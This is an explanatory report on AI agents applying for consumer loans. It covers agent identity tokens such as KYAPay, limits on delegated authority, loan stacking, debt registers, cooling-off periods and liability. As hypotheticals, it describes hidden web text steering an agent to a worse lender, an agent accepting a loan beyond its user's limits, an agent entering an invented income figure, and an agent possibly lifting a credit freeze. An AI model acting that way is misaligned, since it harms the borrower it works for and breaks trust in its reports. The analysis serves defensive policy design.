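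The nurse first proves her identity to an issuer, a company the lender trusts to check people and sign tokens. She might use her driving licence and a selfie, or a mobile driver's licence.

She then tells the agent what she wants: "Find me a $10,000 loan to pay off my cards." That is too vague for a computer to enforce, so software turns it into exact limits. The agent may request rates from up to twenty lenders, submit one full application and borrow no more than $10,000 at no more than 14% interest. Its authority ends on Friday. South suggests using AI to translate the request and fixed rules to enforce the limits. The nurse should read the limits before she approves them, because any mistranslation she approves will be treated as her instruction.

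The issuer signs a token containing the limits. When the agent contacts a lender, the lender's software checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for that lender. If the agent tries to accept an offer with a token that covers only rate comparisons, the lender refuses. The lender still runs its usual identity and credit checks.

Before the loan becomes binding, the lender can ask the nurse directly to approve it. An existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets a service send an approval request to a person's phone while the agent waits. The request could show the loan amount, interest rate and monthly payment. South warns that people who receive too many such requests start approving them by reflex, so one request at the end would probably protect her better than one for each of the twenty lenders.

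Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, uses a similar sequence for shopping. The customer signs a general instruction and later approves a particular purchase. The agent can give the second approval for the customer if the purchase exactly meets the conditions the customer set. A lender has good reason to want the nurse's own approval for a five-year debt, even if the agent's approval may be fine for buying headphones.

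The lender logs who granted the authority, which agent used it and what the nurse approved. According to South, current logs often don't show whether an action was the agent's or its user's. A better log would help settle a dispute in which the nurse says she asked only for quotes.

The nurse may also change her mind. South calls revocation "largely unsolved". The issuer can cancel her grant, but the cancellation may not reach every lender at once, and it may take even longer to reach other agents to which hers has passed part of the job. Limiting how many times a token works keeps the damage small if she can't stop an agent immediately. If the lender has already paid out, cancelling the grant doesn't remove the debt.

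The limit on the number of lenders is the hardest to enforce. Any lender can check that a request is for no more than $10,000, but it can't see how many other lenders the agent has approached. The issuer could keep count if the agent needed a new token for each lender. But a dishonest borrower could still go to a second issuer, or skip the token and use the public form.

### What a KYAPay token contains

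KYAPay is a token format for identifying an agent and letting it pay. Agarwal and Jones (2026) describe it in *KYAPay Token*, a draft dated 16 November 2026. They submitted the draft as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, so it is a proposal and not an agreed standard. Agarwal works for Skyfire, which has a commercial interest in the format.

The identity token identifies the person or organisation behind the agent, the platform that runs it and the agent itself. The issuer signs all three together, so swapping in another person's details invalidates the signature. In the paper's example, the token expires after five minutes.

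By default the token identifies the nurse only by a code. It can include her name, email address or phone number if the lender needs them and she agrees. The draft has no standard field for a date of birth, home address or Social Security number, so a bank would still have to collect these under the CIP Rule.

The token can also list how the issuer verified her identity. A lender should read that list carefully, because Agarwal and colleagues allow issuers to start with as little as an email check and verify further when a website requires it. An issuer that knows which methods it used should list them, but the field is optional.

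KYAPay has no standard field for the size of a loan or the number of lenders either. An issuer can add its own fields, but recipients must ignore any they don't recognise. If the nurse's token had a "compare rates only" field, a lender whose software didn't recognise it would ignore it and might let the agent accept an offer. The limit would protect her only at lenders that had agreed on its meaning. The payment version of the token already has standard fields for the amount and currency of a purchase, so a loan version looks feasible.

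To protect privacy, each lender gets a different code for the nurse. The man who took six loans in a day would also appear under six codes. The lenders would know his name and Social Security number from the application, but the codes wouldn't help them find each other. The issuer must keep a record of every token and its intended recipient, so it could notice that he had approached six lenders in one morning, but the draft doesn't define a way for lenders to ask the issuer about this.

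Anyone who copies an ordinary KYAPay token can use it at the same lender until it expires. The issuer can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that the agent holds, much as a mobile driver's licence depends on a key in the phone. This protection is optional too, partly because Agarwal and colleagues want websites to need very little new software to accept tokens.

### Who vouches for the agent, and who can stop it?

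A KYAPay issuer vouches for an agent after checking the person and the companies involved. Agarwal and colleagues compare issuers to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, but acknowledge that no equivalent system of audits and approved lists exists yet. Each lender has to decide for itself which issuers to trust.

In April, Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust, a service that links a consumer to an agent. Its tokens are to cover identity, consent, delegated authority and transaction risk, according to RegTech Analyst's *Can AI agents be trusted?* Akamai, which screens web traffic, makes a separate check based partly on behaviour. FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026) reports that Experian also keeps a registry of agents with trust scores that change over time.

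Experian, a credit bureau, has records on most US borrowers, so it is well placed to notice when a claimed identity doesn't match them. But if it had mixed up the nurse's file with someone else's, the error could hurt both her credit score and the risk score attached to her agent's request.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise an agent, connect it to a customer and tell whether it is browsing or paying. Another proposal, Web Bot Auth, has the agent's platform sign the agent's web requests. South compares Web Bot Auth to a passport, though it identifies the platform and not the borrower.

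Blycha and colleagues argue that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical permission but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to the responsible person or organisation. Ramil and colleagues propose a system with no central authority, which links an agent's keys to its underlying model, its observed behaviour and a time-limited permission from a human.

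| Proposal | Who vouches for the agent | Who can stop it | Published use or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYAPay | An issuer that has checked the person and the platform | The issuer, by refusing new tokens; any lender, by blocking the person, agent or platform | In use for shopping and publishing sites, according to Skyfire |
| Experian Agent Trust | Experian | Presumably Experian, by lowering the agent's score | Announced with partners in 2026 |
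| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Presumably Visa | Presumably Visa; any shop can also refuse | Test purchase in 2025 |
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's platform | Any website, by rejecting the platform | Cloudflare and others are developing it |
| Independent legal registry | The registry | Includes a "legal kill switch" | Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question |
| Decentralised agent identity | The human owner, through a signed grant | The grant expires | Mathematical proofs |

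KYAPay relies on short expiry times because Agarwal and colleagues define no way to revoke a token. They advise checking the issuer's records before a high-value action, if the issuer allows it. A lender should do this before funding a loan, since even a token that expires in five minutes gives an agent enough time to accept one.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that companies selling agent credentials and checks used incompatible formats and disagreed on whom to trust and what a delegation means. A lender might have to support several systems, or pick one and turn away customers whose agents use another.

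There is some evidence that the basic technology works. In December 2025 Skyfire demonstrated a prototype agent that shopped for and bought headphones in a controlled environment, using KYAPay and Visa's system. Skyfire also says that Akamai's network now checks agents' identity tokens in normal operation. Skyfire's figure of roughly 150 billion bot requests a day covers all bot traffic on that network, not just requests from agents with tokens.

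None of these examples involves a loan. They show that a website can recognise a token and let an agent through. A lender would need to know much more, such as how often agents with tokens exceed their users' instructions, how many honest applicants fail the issuer's checks, and whether loans made through verified agents default less often.

### What a valid token can't show

Agarwal and colleagues want websites to ask "did a verified human authorize this agent?" instead of whether the visitor is human. For the man with six loans, the answer would be yes all six times, because he used his own name and authorised every application. A token describes the permission he gave the agent, and no field in it could show that he plans to disappear with the money.

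A thief who fools an issuer could get a valid token in a victim's name, and that one mistake would affect many lenders. If an identity check lets through 5% of fakes, a thief who tries twenty lenders separately will get past one on average. If all twenty rely on one issuer, a single attempt has a 5% chance of getting past them all, so the thief reaches the same average with one attempt instead of twenty. An issuer may be able to afford a much better check than a small lender can, but a lender that also keeps its own check doesn't have to depend on the issuer's being better.

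An honest person's agent can also go wrong after the issuer has signed the token. Hidden text on a web page might persuade the agent to choose a particular lender. The nurse would then get a $10,000 loan, within her limits and with a valid signature, but at a worse rate than she could have had elsewhere. Malicious software on the agent's computer could also misuse the agent's keys, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that their tokens can't prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Tight limits and a final approval by the nurse reduce the harm, but they don't settle who is liable for the rest.

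Know Your Agent systems could also favour large technology companies. A KYAPay token must name the platform that runs the agent, and the lender must already trust the issuer. A big platform can arrange this once for millions of users, but someone who runs an open model on a laptop may find no issuer willing to vouch for it. A new agent would also have no record in a registry that scores past behaviour, much as a young borrower starts without a credit history. South warns of a "two-tiered web" in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

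### When a lender refuses an honest applicant

US lenders that refuse someone credit must tell them why. In an August letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained that the law requires specific reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's credit score was too low. The reasons must also accurately describe what the lender considered, even if AI made the decision.

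If a lender refused the nurse because her application looked automated, a notice that gave her income as the reason would therefore be wrong, and "did not meet our standards" would be too vague. The lender could instead write "We could not confirm that you authorised the software that applied for you", so that she would know what to fix.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) notes that the requirement itself comes from Regulation B, and that the 2026 amendments to the regulation left it unchanged.

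A lender can explain a decision only if it knows how the decision was made. Guda and colleagues describe a working system in which AI agents checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. But an internal audit found logs that nobody could match to individual decisions. It also found that someone had left an outdated policy in the files the system searched, so the system demanded extra verification from honest customers who no longer needed it.

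The nurse might get no explanation if the lender's website blocks her agent before it submits the form. Skyfire advertises that Akamai can decide whether to block an agent before its request reaches the website owner's computers. The lender would then have no application to refuse and probably no duty to send a notice. Her agent might report only that the website didn't work. A lender that blocks agents could reduce this problem with a message telling the user how to apply in person or by phone.

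People who want a bank account have weaker rights than people who want a loan. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a bank that turns someone away because of a consumer report must send a notice naming the company that supplied it, but doesn't have to say which item caused the refusal. If the bank didn't use a consumer report, it doesn't have to send that notice. Many courts have also ruled that consumers can't sue over missing notices. The organisation wants Congress to make banks give reasons for refusing accounts too, and to let people dispute those reasons. It also wants Congress to monitor how consumer law applies to AI agents.

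The letter gives an example of how much harm an automated fraud system can do. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed between 2011 and 2016. The bank had relied largely on automated fraud detection. Those existing customers could at least see that their money was missing, but an applicant whose agent never gets past the first page may not know that anything has gone wrong.

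### Shopping around

Full applications usually leave hard inquiries on the nurse's file, and twenty of them might lead later lenders to refuse her. A grant should therefore set separate limits for rate checks and full applications. An agent that can't tell which kind of inquiry a lender will make should stop and ask her.

Lenders may also need to change how they interpret several applications made in quick succession. In ID Analytics' data, 18.2% of people defaulted when the loan was their third application in an hour, compared with 2.8% when it was their first. Suppose agents bring in four honest comparison shoppers, who default at the lower rate, for each person who would already have applied three times in an hour. The group's default rate would fall to about 5.9%. A lender that still relied on the old figure would overestimate the group's risk threefold and refuse many good customers.

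A token could show the lender that the nurse wants only one loan, however many applications her agent sends. But the man with six loans could present the same kind of token, so it would do little to help the lender tell them apart unless the issuer cancelled the grant as soon as he accepted his first offer. Each lender would have to tell the issuer about an acceptance immediately, and KYAPay doesn't require that.

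## Can shared records or waiting periods stop several loans being taken at once?

The man who borrowed $90,000 from six lenders in a day can prove who he is, and his agent can carry valid proof that he authorized it. A lender can stop him only by learning about the other loans before it pays out. Lenders could share records sooner or release the money later, and each measure makes up for a weakness in the other.

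### Why faster reporting isn't enough

If the lenders had known about each other's loans, he would have got only two of the six $15,000 loans, or $30,000. If every lender decides within a minute and pays at 9:00 the next morning, the total he can borrow depends on when lenders make a record and how quickly he applies.

| When each lender makes a record | Six applications at noon on Monday | One application a day, at noon |
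|---|---|---|
| In a report at the end of the month | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| When it pays out | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| At application, after checking for other records | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| At application, before checking for other records | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If lenders reported each loan when they funded it, the reporting lag would fall from weeks to almost nothing, which would stop a borrower who applies to one lender a day. But at noon on Monday none of the six applications is a loan yet, so the lenders have nothing to report. Checking the applicant's file again just before payment would help if the lenders paid at different times, but if all six pay at 9:00, the second check will find no other loans.

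Recording applications instead of loans helps only if each lender records the application before checking the shared record. Suppose lender A checks the record at 12:00:00 and finds nothing, and lender B does the same two seconds later. A approves the loan and records it at 12:00:05, and B does the same at 12:00:07. Neither lender has seen the other's entry, even though both followed the rules. People who fill in their own forms rarely apply that fast, but an agent could easily send six applications within a few seconds.

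The gap closes if each lender records the application before checking for others. If A records its entry at 12:00:00 and B at 12:00:02, B will find A's entry when it checks. However close together the two entries are, the lender that records second will always find the first entry.

### Pending, confirmed or released

Lenders need a rule for counting pending applications, because these are not yet debts. A shared register could place a hold on the borrower's capacity to take on debt, much as a hotel reserves money on a guest's card before it knows the final bill.

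The first two lenders each place a hold in the register for the man's application, and the register counts the monthly payments as if he already owed them. A third loan would take him past the 40% limit, so the third lender refuses and releases its hold. When the first two lenders pay out, they confirm their holds, which become ordinary loan records. If either had refused him, or he had turned down its offer, that lender would have released its hold and made room for another lender.

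Holds could easily hurt honest people. If the nurse applies to three lenders to find the best offer on one $10,000 loan, the register would count $30,000. The register could let her mark the three applications as alternatives, so that only the largest counts and the other two lapse when she signs. The man could mark his applications the same way, but the register would then cancel the other five after his first loan. A grant of authority limited to one loan depends on each lender reporting an acceptance, whereas the register would enforce the limit itself.

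Holds also need to expire, perhaps after a day, in case a lender forgets to release one. Otherwise a thief who applied in the nurse's name could stop her from borrowing even if every lender turned the thief down. The register should also send her a notice of each new entry for the same reason.

### What lenders can buy now

Existing products check for signs of stacking but don't place holds. Equifax Canada sells Loan Stacking Intercept, a tool aimed mainly at car lenders. It checks for matching credit inquiries over periods from 24 hours to 30 days and gives the lender a score and a count of suspicious events before the final decision. Several inquiries for the same type of asset at different lenders within a short time will trigger it.

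This should work faster than waiting for a loan to appear on a credit report, but only if lenders make their inquiries early enough. Some US online lenders have made hard inquiries only just before funding. If a Canadian lender did the same, the tool would have little to detect. A buyer who asks three dealerships for finance on the same day would also look much like a stacker. Equifax Canada promises fewer false positives but gives no error rates.

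In January 2026 the US parent company launched Credit Abuse Risk, a model designed to detect both loan stacking and credit washing. Equifax (2026) says lenders can use it when preselecting people for offers, assessing applications or reviewing existing accounts. Equifax's *Credit Abuse Risk* (2026), a product sheet, lists credit cards, car loans, personal loans and "buy now, pay later" among the products the model covers. The model gives each applicant a score from 1 to 990, with up to five reasons for it.

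The published evidence comes from the company's own tests. Alan and Singh (2026), in *A Layered Defense Against First-Party Fraud*, report that the model was three times better than a credit score at catching loan stacking. This is a weak comparison, because credit scores aren't designed to find people who plan to default. The 1% of applicants with the worst scores from the model included just over 8% of all problem accounts. If 100 of 10,000 applicants were problem accounts, a lender that refused the worst 1% would catch about eight of them, miss about 92, and turn away about 92 other people.

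One of Alan and Singh's headline figures also can't be right as stated. They say that one in 14 applicants whom credit scores rate as safe show high-risk patterns, and that these people go bad at 53 times the rate of the safe group overall. That would give a fourteenth of the group almost four times as many bad accounts as the whole group has. Elsewhere they put the high-risk share at 0.36%, with a bad rate 15 to 30 times higher, which is possible. Lenders can ask Equifax to run the model on their past applications, and would be wise to do so before paying for it.

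Lenders can also join a private network that shares applications. Sardine's *What is Loan stacking?* says that such networks show inquiries and approvals at other members almost immediately. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, gives no results to support this. To catch applications sent at the same time, a network would also need to record and check them in the right order.

### Norway's debt register

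Norway built a national debt register partly to make it harder to borrow from many lenders who couldn't see each other's loans, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Government proposes new debt register* (2016). Consumer debt was growing by nearly 10% a year. The register opened in 2019, and the law requires banks and finance companies to report to it, according to the card issuer EnterCard.

Norway licensed two debt register operators. According to Eurocard, one collects the data in a central database, while the other runs a portal that queries the banks directly each time a lender makes a request. The register covers unsecured debt, including credit limits the borrower hasn't used yet, so it would show lenders that someone had opened several cards even if they hadn't spent anything on them.

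Statistics Norway reports that unsecured debt in Norway fell about 15%, from NOK 131.5 billion in 2019 to NOK 112.1 billion in 2021, and the number of borrowers fell by 11%. Debt had grown throughout the 2000s and up to 2020, but it is hard to say how much of the reversal Norway's debt register caused. People spent less during the pandemic, and Norwegian banks also face strict rules on assessing borrowers. Some homeowners may have moved card debt into their mortgages, which the register doesn't cover.

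The fall in total debt doesn't show how many people had been stacking loans, or how many stopped. The register also appears to list debts and agreed credit limits but not pending applications, so two Norwegian lenders deciding at the same time could presumably each approve a loan without knowing about the other's.

Science Norway reports that researchers at OsloMet university found that lenders unanimously supported the register and wanted it to cover mortgages and car loans too. They also found that some people, especially those who don't own a home, had more trouble getting a loan. Some of those people would have taken on debts they couldn't repay, but others may have lost access to credit they could afford.

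### What a wait can do

A lender can also give slow records time to catch up. Let W be the wait between signing a loan and paying it out, and let d be the time a signed agreement takes to appear in the shared record. If every lender records agreements at signing and looks again just before paying, a lender that signs second will always find the first agreement when

d ≤ W

A 48-hour wait would therefore be long enough if lenders report once a day, but a four-hour wait would not. With monthly reporting, the wait would have to last a month. Lenders would still need a rule for which one withdraws when two discover they have signed loans with the same borrower, such as giving priority to the loan signed first.

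Without the second look, the wait wouldn't stop deliberate stacking, because the man with six loans would still get his $90,000, on Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

A wait may also reduce defaults by giving borrowers time to reconsider or to plan for the payments. That could explain the result in *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023), which compared borrowers from an online lender in Mexico who were just on either side of a cut-off that determined how quickly they got their money. Doubling the delivery time from ten to twenty hours cut the likelihood of default by 21%. The study covers short-term loans from one company, so the effect could be smaller for a $10,000 loan that someone has spent weeks considering.

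### Russia's waiting periods

Since 1 September 2025, Russian lenders have had to wait before paying out many consumer loans. The Bank of Russia's *Cooling-off period of 4 to 48 hours to be set for loans* (2025) describes a four-hour wait for loans of 50,000 to 200,000 roubles (about $600 to $2,400 when the rule began) and a 48-hour wait for larger ones. Borrowers can cancel during the wait, according to the Bank of Russia's *Cooling-off period for consumer loans and microloans to become effective* (2025).

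Mortgages, education loans and loans under 50,000 roubles are exempt. So are car loans paid directly to the dealer, credit purchases made in person, loans with a co-borrower or guarantor, and refinancing that doesn't increase the debt. Most of these exemptions make sense for an anti-fraud rule, because a thief either can't easily take the money or has to appear in a shop.

The rule mainly protects people whom fraudsters have talked into borrowing and handing over the money, often by telephone. These victims apply in their own names and pass every identity check, so time to think may be the best protection they have. Russian banks already used a similar delay, holding transfers to suspicious accounts for two days. Interfax's *Large banks freeze around 300,000 transfers monthly* (2025) reports that 60% of the customers escape the fraudsters in that time. Time to think does not deter borrowers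 who are committing the fraud themselves.

Fraudsters took 7.8 billion roubles of borrowed money from customers of large banks in 2025, 39.2% less than in 2024, according to the Bank of Russia's summary of the year, *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026).

The waiting period can't explain all of that. Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia estimates credit fraud in largest banks* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 12.8 billion roubles, or about 1.07 billion a month. At that rate, thefts would have reached 8.5 billion roubles by the end of August 2025, before the wait began. That is more than the total for all of 2025, so loan fraud must already have been falling.

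Credit applications were also 15% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Bank of Russia's *Аналитический обзор системы кредитной информации по итогам первого полугодия 2025 года* (2025), a review of the credit bureaus. The Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* found that the total amount stolen from bank customers rose by 6.4%, so some fraudsters may have turned to victims' savings instead.

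The waiting period doesn't seem to have stopped lending from growing. The credit bureau Scoring.ru (2026) counted 10.1 million consumer loans in the first five months of 2026, 37.7% more than in the same months of 2025. Falling interest rates probably helped, so lending might have grown faster without the rule.

From 31 December 2026, lenders and credit bureaus in Russia must exchange anti-fraud information in close to real time. The Bank of Russia says this should help when fraudsters push someone into taking several loans at once from different lenders. Combined with a 48-hour wait and a second check before the money is paid out, it could also stop borrowers who deliberately take several loans at once. Other countries would benefit from measured results, especially if the central bank counts these cases separately from other fraud.

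### Freezes and borrowing bans

People can also block new loans in their own names in advance. In the United States, anyone can freeze their credit file at no charge, which stops a bureau from giving it to most new lenders. Each of the three national bureaus runs its own freeze and must lift it within an hour of an online or phone request.

A freeze works well against a thief who has the nurse's details but can't lift it. It can also restrain her own agent. If she lifts the freeze only for the afternoon on which she wants to borrow, an agent that keeps applying the next day will usually be unable to get a loan. This depends on her keeping the password from the agent, which could otherwise lift the freeze itself. A freeze won't stop someone who stacks loans in his own name, since he can lift it whenever he likes. A company that never orders a report from the frozen bureau can also still approve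 the loan.

Russia has gone further with a voluntary borrowing ban, which began on 1 March 2025. People can set the ban for free through the government's online portal, and it is recorded in their credit history. Lenders must check for a ban and refuse the loan if there is one. By December 2026 the ban was in force for 23.2 million people, according to RT's *Почти 30 млн россиян оформили самозапрет на выдачу кредитов* (2026). Russians had also made 4.2 million requests to lift one.

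The Bank of Russia's *Self-ban on loans and microloans* (2025) reports that nearly 92% of people who set a ban in the first month chose the strictest version, which covers all consumer loans, both online and in person, and that 44% had no loan at the time. A ban barely inconveniences someone who has no plans to borrow, and it works without anyone having to detect fraud.

Lenders haven't always obeyed these bans. In November 2026 a central bank official said that microlenders, which make small and often expensive loans, had failed to check for a ban almost a million times. They had made about 2,800 loans to people who had a ban, and so had explicitly asked lenders to refuse them, according to APN's *Банк России фиксирует огромное количество нарушений самозапрета на кредиты* (2026). That is a small number compared with 23 million bans.

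The idea has spread to other countries. Kun.uz's *Over 2.2 million people in Uzbekistan activate voluntary self-ban on loans* (2026) counts users as of April, and Akchabar's *Almost 280,000 people have activated a self-imposed credit ban* (2026) counts users in Kyrgyzstan. These figures show that the option is popular, but they don't measure how much fraud it prevents.

### Who pays for the delay?

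Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of $10,000, and 50 of them go to deliberate stackers who repay nothing. The lender loses $500,000. If a 48-hour wait and a second check stopped half of them, it would save $250,000, or about $25 for each honest borrower.

A two-day delay would cost the nurse less than that, about $4 in extra interest if she is replacing card debt at 22% with a loan at 14%. But someone who can't get to work until a garage repairs the car might lose two days' pay, while the lender keeps most of the saving unless competition forces it to charge less. The calculation also leaves out customers who leave for a faster lender.

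Exempting small loans from the waiting period, as Russia does, spares many people a delay in an emergency, but it also lets borrowers take several small loans at once. Someone could borrow 294,000 roubles without waiting by taking six loans of 49,000 roubles, while a single loan of that size would take 48 hours. About 1% of Russian microlenders' customers have 25 to 50 microloans or more, according to RT's *Глава департамента ЦБ* (2026). A limit on a borrower's total new debt over several days would close this gap, but lenders could apply it only if they had a shared record.

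In 2025 Russian lawmakers were working on a stricter rule for loans that cost more than 100% a year. A borrower could have only one such loan at a time and would have to wait before taking the next. The rule would also protect people who stack loans because they are short of money, though it would leave some of them with nobody willing to lend to them.

A lender could instead delay only the applications that look risky. Burlando and colleagues suggest slowing credit selectively, and Sardine advises lenders to hold back the money when they suspect stacking. If the shared record shows no other pending application, the borrower with the broken car can get the money at once. If it shows three, the lender can wait a day to see what happens to those applications. A false alarm would then delay an honest comparison shopper by a day, which does much less harm than refusing the loan.

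### Privacy, credit-reporting law and competition

A register of pending applications would reveal more than a credit report does, including that the nurse had asked six lenders for money this week, even if she never borrowed any. In Norway, lenders need a valid consent for each request, and Norsk Gjeldsinformasjon, which runs the query portal, doesn't name the other creditors in its answers. A US register could leave out creditors' names too, because a lender deciding on a new loan mostly needs to know the total payments and how much is pending.

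The portal design avoids one large database that criminals could steal. But it is less suitable for holds, because no single computer records which application came first. A central register could establish the order while storing very little, such as a coded identity number, an amount and an expiry time.

In the United States, a company that sold lenders information about pending applications for use in credit decisions would almost certainly count as a credit bureau under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Lenders would need a permissible purpose to see an applicant's record, and would have to tell the applicant if it contributed to a refusal. Equifax says its model uses data covered by the Act and supplies reasons that lenders can give applicants. "You have other applications pending" would at least be a reason the nurse could understand and act on.

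Correcting a mistake would be harder. A credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but the nurse could lose a loan within an hour because of a false hold. The register would need to remove entries much faster, perhaps by letting her cancel any application she didn't make.

Sharing also changes how lenders compete. Briglevics, Karapetyan and colleagues (2023) studied banks that share information on borrowers' debts and point out that the overall effect isn't obvious in advance, even though sharing makes it cheaper to grant a loan. A bank that already knows the nurse well loses some of its advantage when rivals can see her debts. She may get a better rate as a result, but the bank has a reason not to take part. A lender could also misuse a hold by registering it early and releasing it late to keep her from going elsewhere. Automatic expiry and her right to cancel would limit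 this.

Lenders also compete on speed. A lender that adds a waiting period on its own may lose impatient customers to one that pays the same day. It should also lose some borrowers who deliberately stack loans, since they have good reason to avoid the wait. The waiting period could therefore benefit that lender while sending fraud to its competitors.

### Lenders outside the system

The man can borrow $15,000 more for each lender that doesn't use the register. If all six use it, he can borrow $30,000. If one stays out, he can get two loans from members and one from the outsider, for a total of $45,000. If three stay out, he can get $75,000, which is not much less than he could borrow with no register.

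US law doesn't require lenders to report to credit bureaus, so a voluntary register would probably start with large gaps. A register that covered only personal loans would also miss debts to companies that people don't think of as lenders, such as phone companies. Equifax describes "device stacking", in which someone opens accounts with several phone companies at once and gets an expensive handset from each on monthly payments.

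Making participation compulsory helps, but companies may relabel their loans to escape the rules. *Центробанк зафиксировал недобросовестные схемы обхода ограничений на рынке МФО* (Тюлюбаева, 2026) reports that the Russian central bank caught 127 microlenders disguising ordinary consumer loans as small-business loans. The bank also found that more than 19 billion roubles of loans had moved artificially from microlenders to credit cooperatives. One scheme used credit lines with terms of more than a thousand years. A US register that covered banks but not other finance companies, or consumer loans but not merchant cash advances, would encourage lenders to do the same.

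## Who bears the loss, and how might liability change?

No register, credential or waiting period will stop every bad loan, and how the law divides the losses affects how much lenders, verification companies and agent providers spend on preventing them. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. US courts would have to apply older rules on contracts, agency, identity theft and fraud, and state law or the wording of a loan agreement could change the result.

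### An agent accepts a loan its principal didn't want

Suppose the nurse asks her agent only to compare rates, but it accepts a $10,000 loan, and the money reaches her account the next morning.

A borrower can't escape a debt merely because software signed the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows software to form contracts. Most states, though not New York, have adopted it, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. Massachusetts's version of the rule, *Section 14*, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. Under UETA's official comments, if a computer orders goods within limits its owner has set, the orders count as the owner's acts.

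The nurse's agent exceeded her limits, and UETA leaves the effect of that to other law. If the agent were human, it would have no actual authority to borrow, because she never gave it permission, but it might still have apparent authority. FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet* explains that apparent authority arises when someone's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that an agent acts for that person. The lender could argue that the nurse created that impression by giving the agent her payslips, Social Security number and access to her email account. The argument would be much weaker if the lender had received a signed grant that said "compare rates only", so a credential that records her limits could help her in court as well as on the lender's website.

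Agency law may not apply to software at all, though. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A court that took this view might treat the acceptance as the nurse's own act and leave her to argue that it was a mistake. UETA's special rule on mistakes covers an error a person makes while dealing with the other side's software, not an error made by the person's own software. Under the general law of mistake, she would have the best chance if the lender knew or should have known that something was wrong.

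The nurse could also object that she never saw the loan's terms. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that federal law on electronic disclosures assumes a consumer will receive and review them, but leaves unclear whether sending them to an agent is enough. A lender can avoid this dispute and most of the others by sending the terms to her directly and waiting for her approval.

If she finds an unwanted loan, she should tell the lender at once and leave the money alone, because using it could look like acceptance. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co* (2004), an employee had charged her company's card account without permission. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had given the employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills in full.

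Returning the money quickly keeps the loss small. If the lender deducted a 5% fee, the nurse received $9,500. After five days at 14% interest she would owe about $10,019, so the mistake would cost her $519. Borrowers in the UK and the European Union can usually withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days and pay interest only for the days they had the money. That right would solve most of her problem, and nobody would have to decide what her agent was allowed to do. US federal law gives her no such right for an ordinary unsecured loan.

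### A thief's agent borrows in a victim's name

A thief can't make the nurse liable just by using her name. Under UETA, an electronic signature is attributable to a person only if it was that person's act, and apparent authority must come from something she did. A lender that sued her would have to prove that she agreed to the loan.

Under the federal credit card statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and owes nothing unless the card is an "accepted" one. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* defines this as a card that the cardholder applied for and received, or has signed, used or authorised someone else to use. A card that a thief ordered to his own address meets none of these conditions, so the nurse should owe nothing.

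The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps her clear her record. Once she sends a credit bureau proof of her identity and an identity theft report, the bureau has four business days to block the false debt from her file. A lender notified of the block can't sell the debt or send it to a collection agency. She can also demand a free copy of the application, which might identify the company whose agent submitted it, if the lender kept that information.

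A bureau can refuse the block if the consumer received money from the loan. This makes it harder to use an identity theft report for credit washing, but it would probably also deny a block to the nurse whose agent borrowed without permission, since the $10,000 went to her account.

Better identity checks could make it harder for a genuine victim to win a dispute. UETA lets a lender prove who signed by showing that a security procedure worked. A typed name and Social Security number are weak evidence, because anyone could have bought them. A signature from a mobile driver's licence on the nurse's phone is much stronger evidence, even if a thief had stolen the phone and learned her PIN. Lenders that adopt such credentials should have less fraud, but they may shift some of the remaining losses to victims who can't explain how the thief gained access.

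### An agent invents an income figure

Suppose now that the nurse wants the loan. She earns $52,000 a year, but her agent can't find a payslip and enters $78,000. She already pays $1,600 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add $233. Her total debt payments would be 28% of the monthly income her agent reported but 42% of what she actually earns, so a lender with a 40% limit would have refused her if it had known her true income.

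A borrower still owes the money if her AI agent makes an error in her application. A false statement about something important can allow the lender to cancel the contract, even if she made it innocently, and she would then have to return what she borrowed.

Whether she has committed a crime depends on what she knew. Federal bank fraud requires a person to act "knowingly", and a separate offence covers knowingly making a false statement to influence a bank's decision on a loan. Wire fraud, which can also cover non-bank lenders, requires an intent to defraud. If she never saw the figure, she lacks the knowledge these offences require. If she noticed it on the final page and signed anyway, her defence is much weaker.

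An instruction such as "put whatever gets me approved" falls in between. Courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. The best evidence would be a log of her instructions and the agent's entries, which could either clear or convict her.

The software can't be guilty of a crime. Prosecuting the company behind it would generally require proof that people there knew about the false figures, and a few random errors wouldn't prove that. Civil claims look more promising, at least in theory. Bankers, regulators and consumer advocates at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium suggested that users might sue the provider of a faulty agent, or that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat some failures as unfair or deceptive practices. They doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, because lawsuits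 are expensive and most online services have arbitration clauses that restrict group actions.

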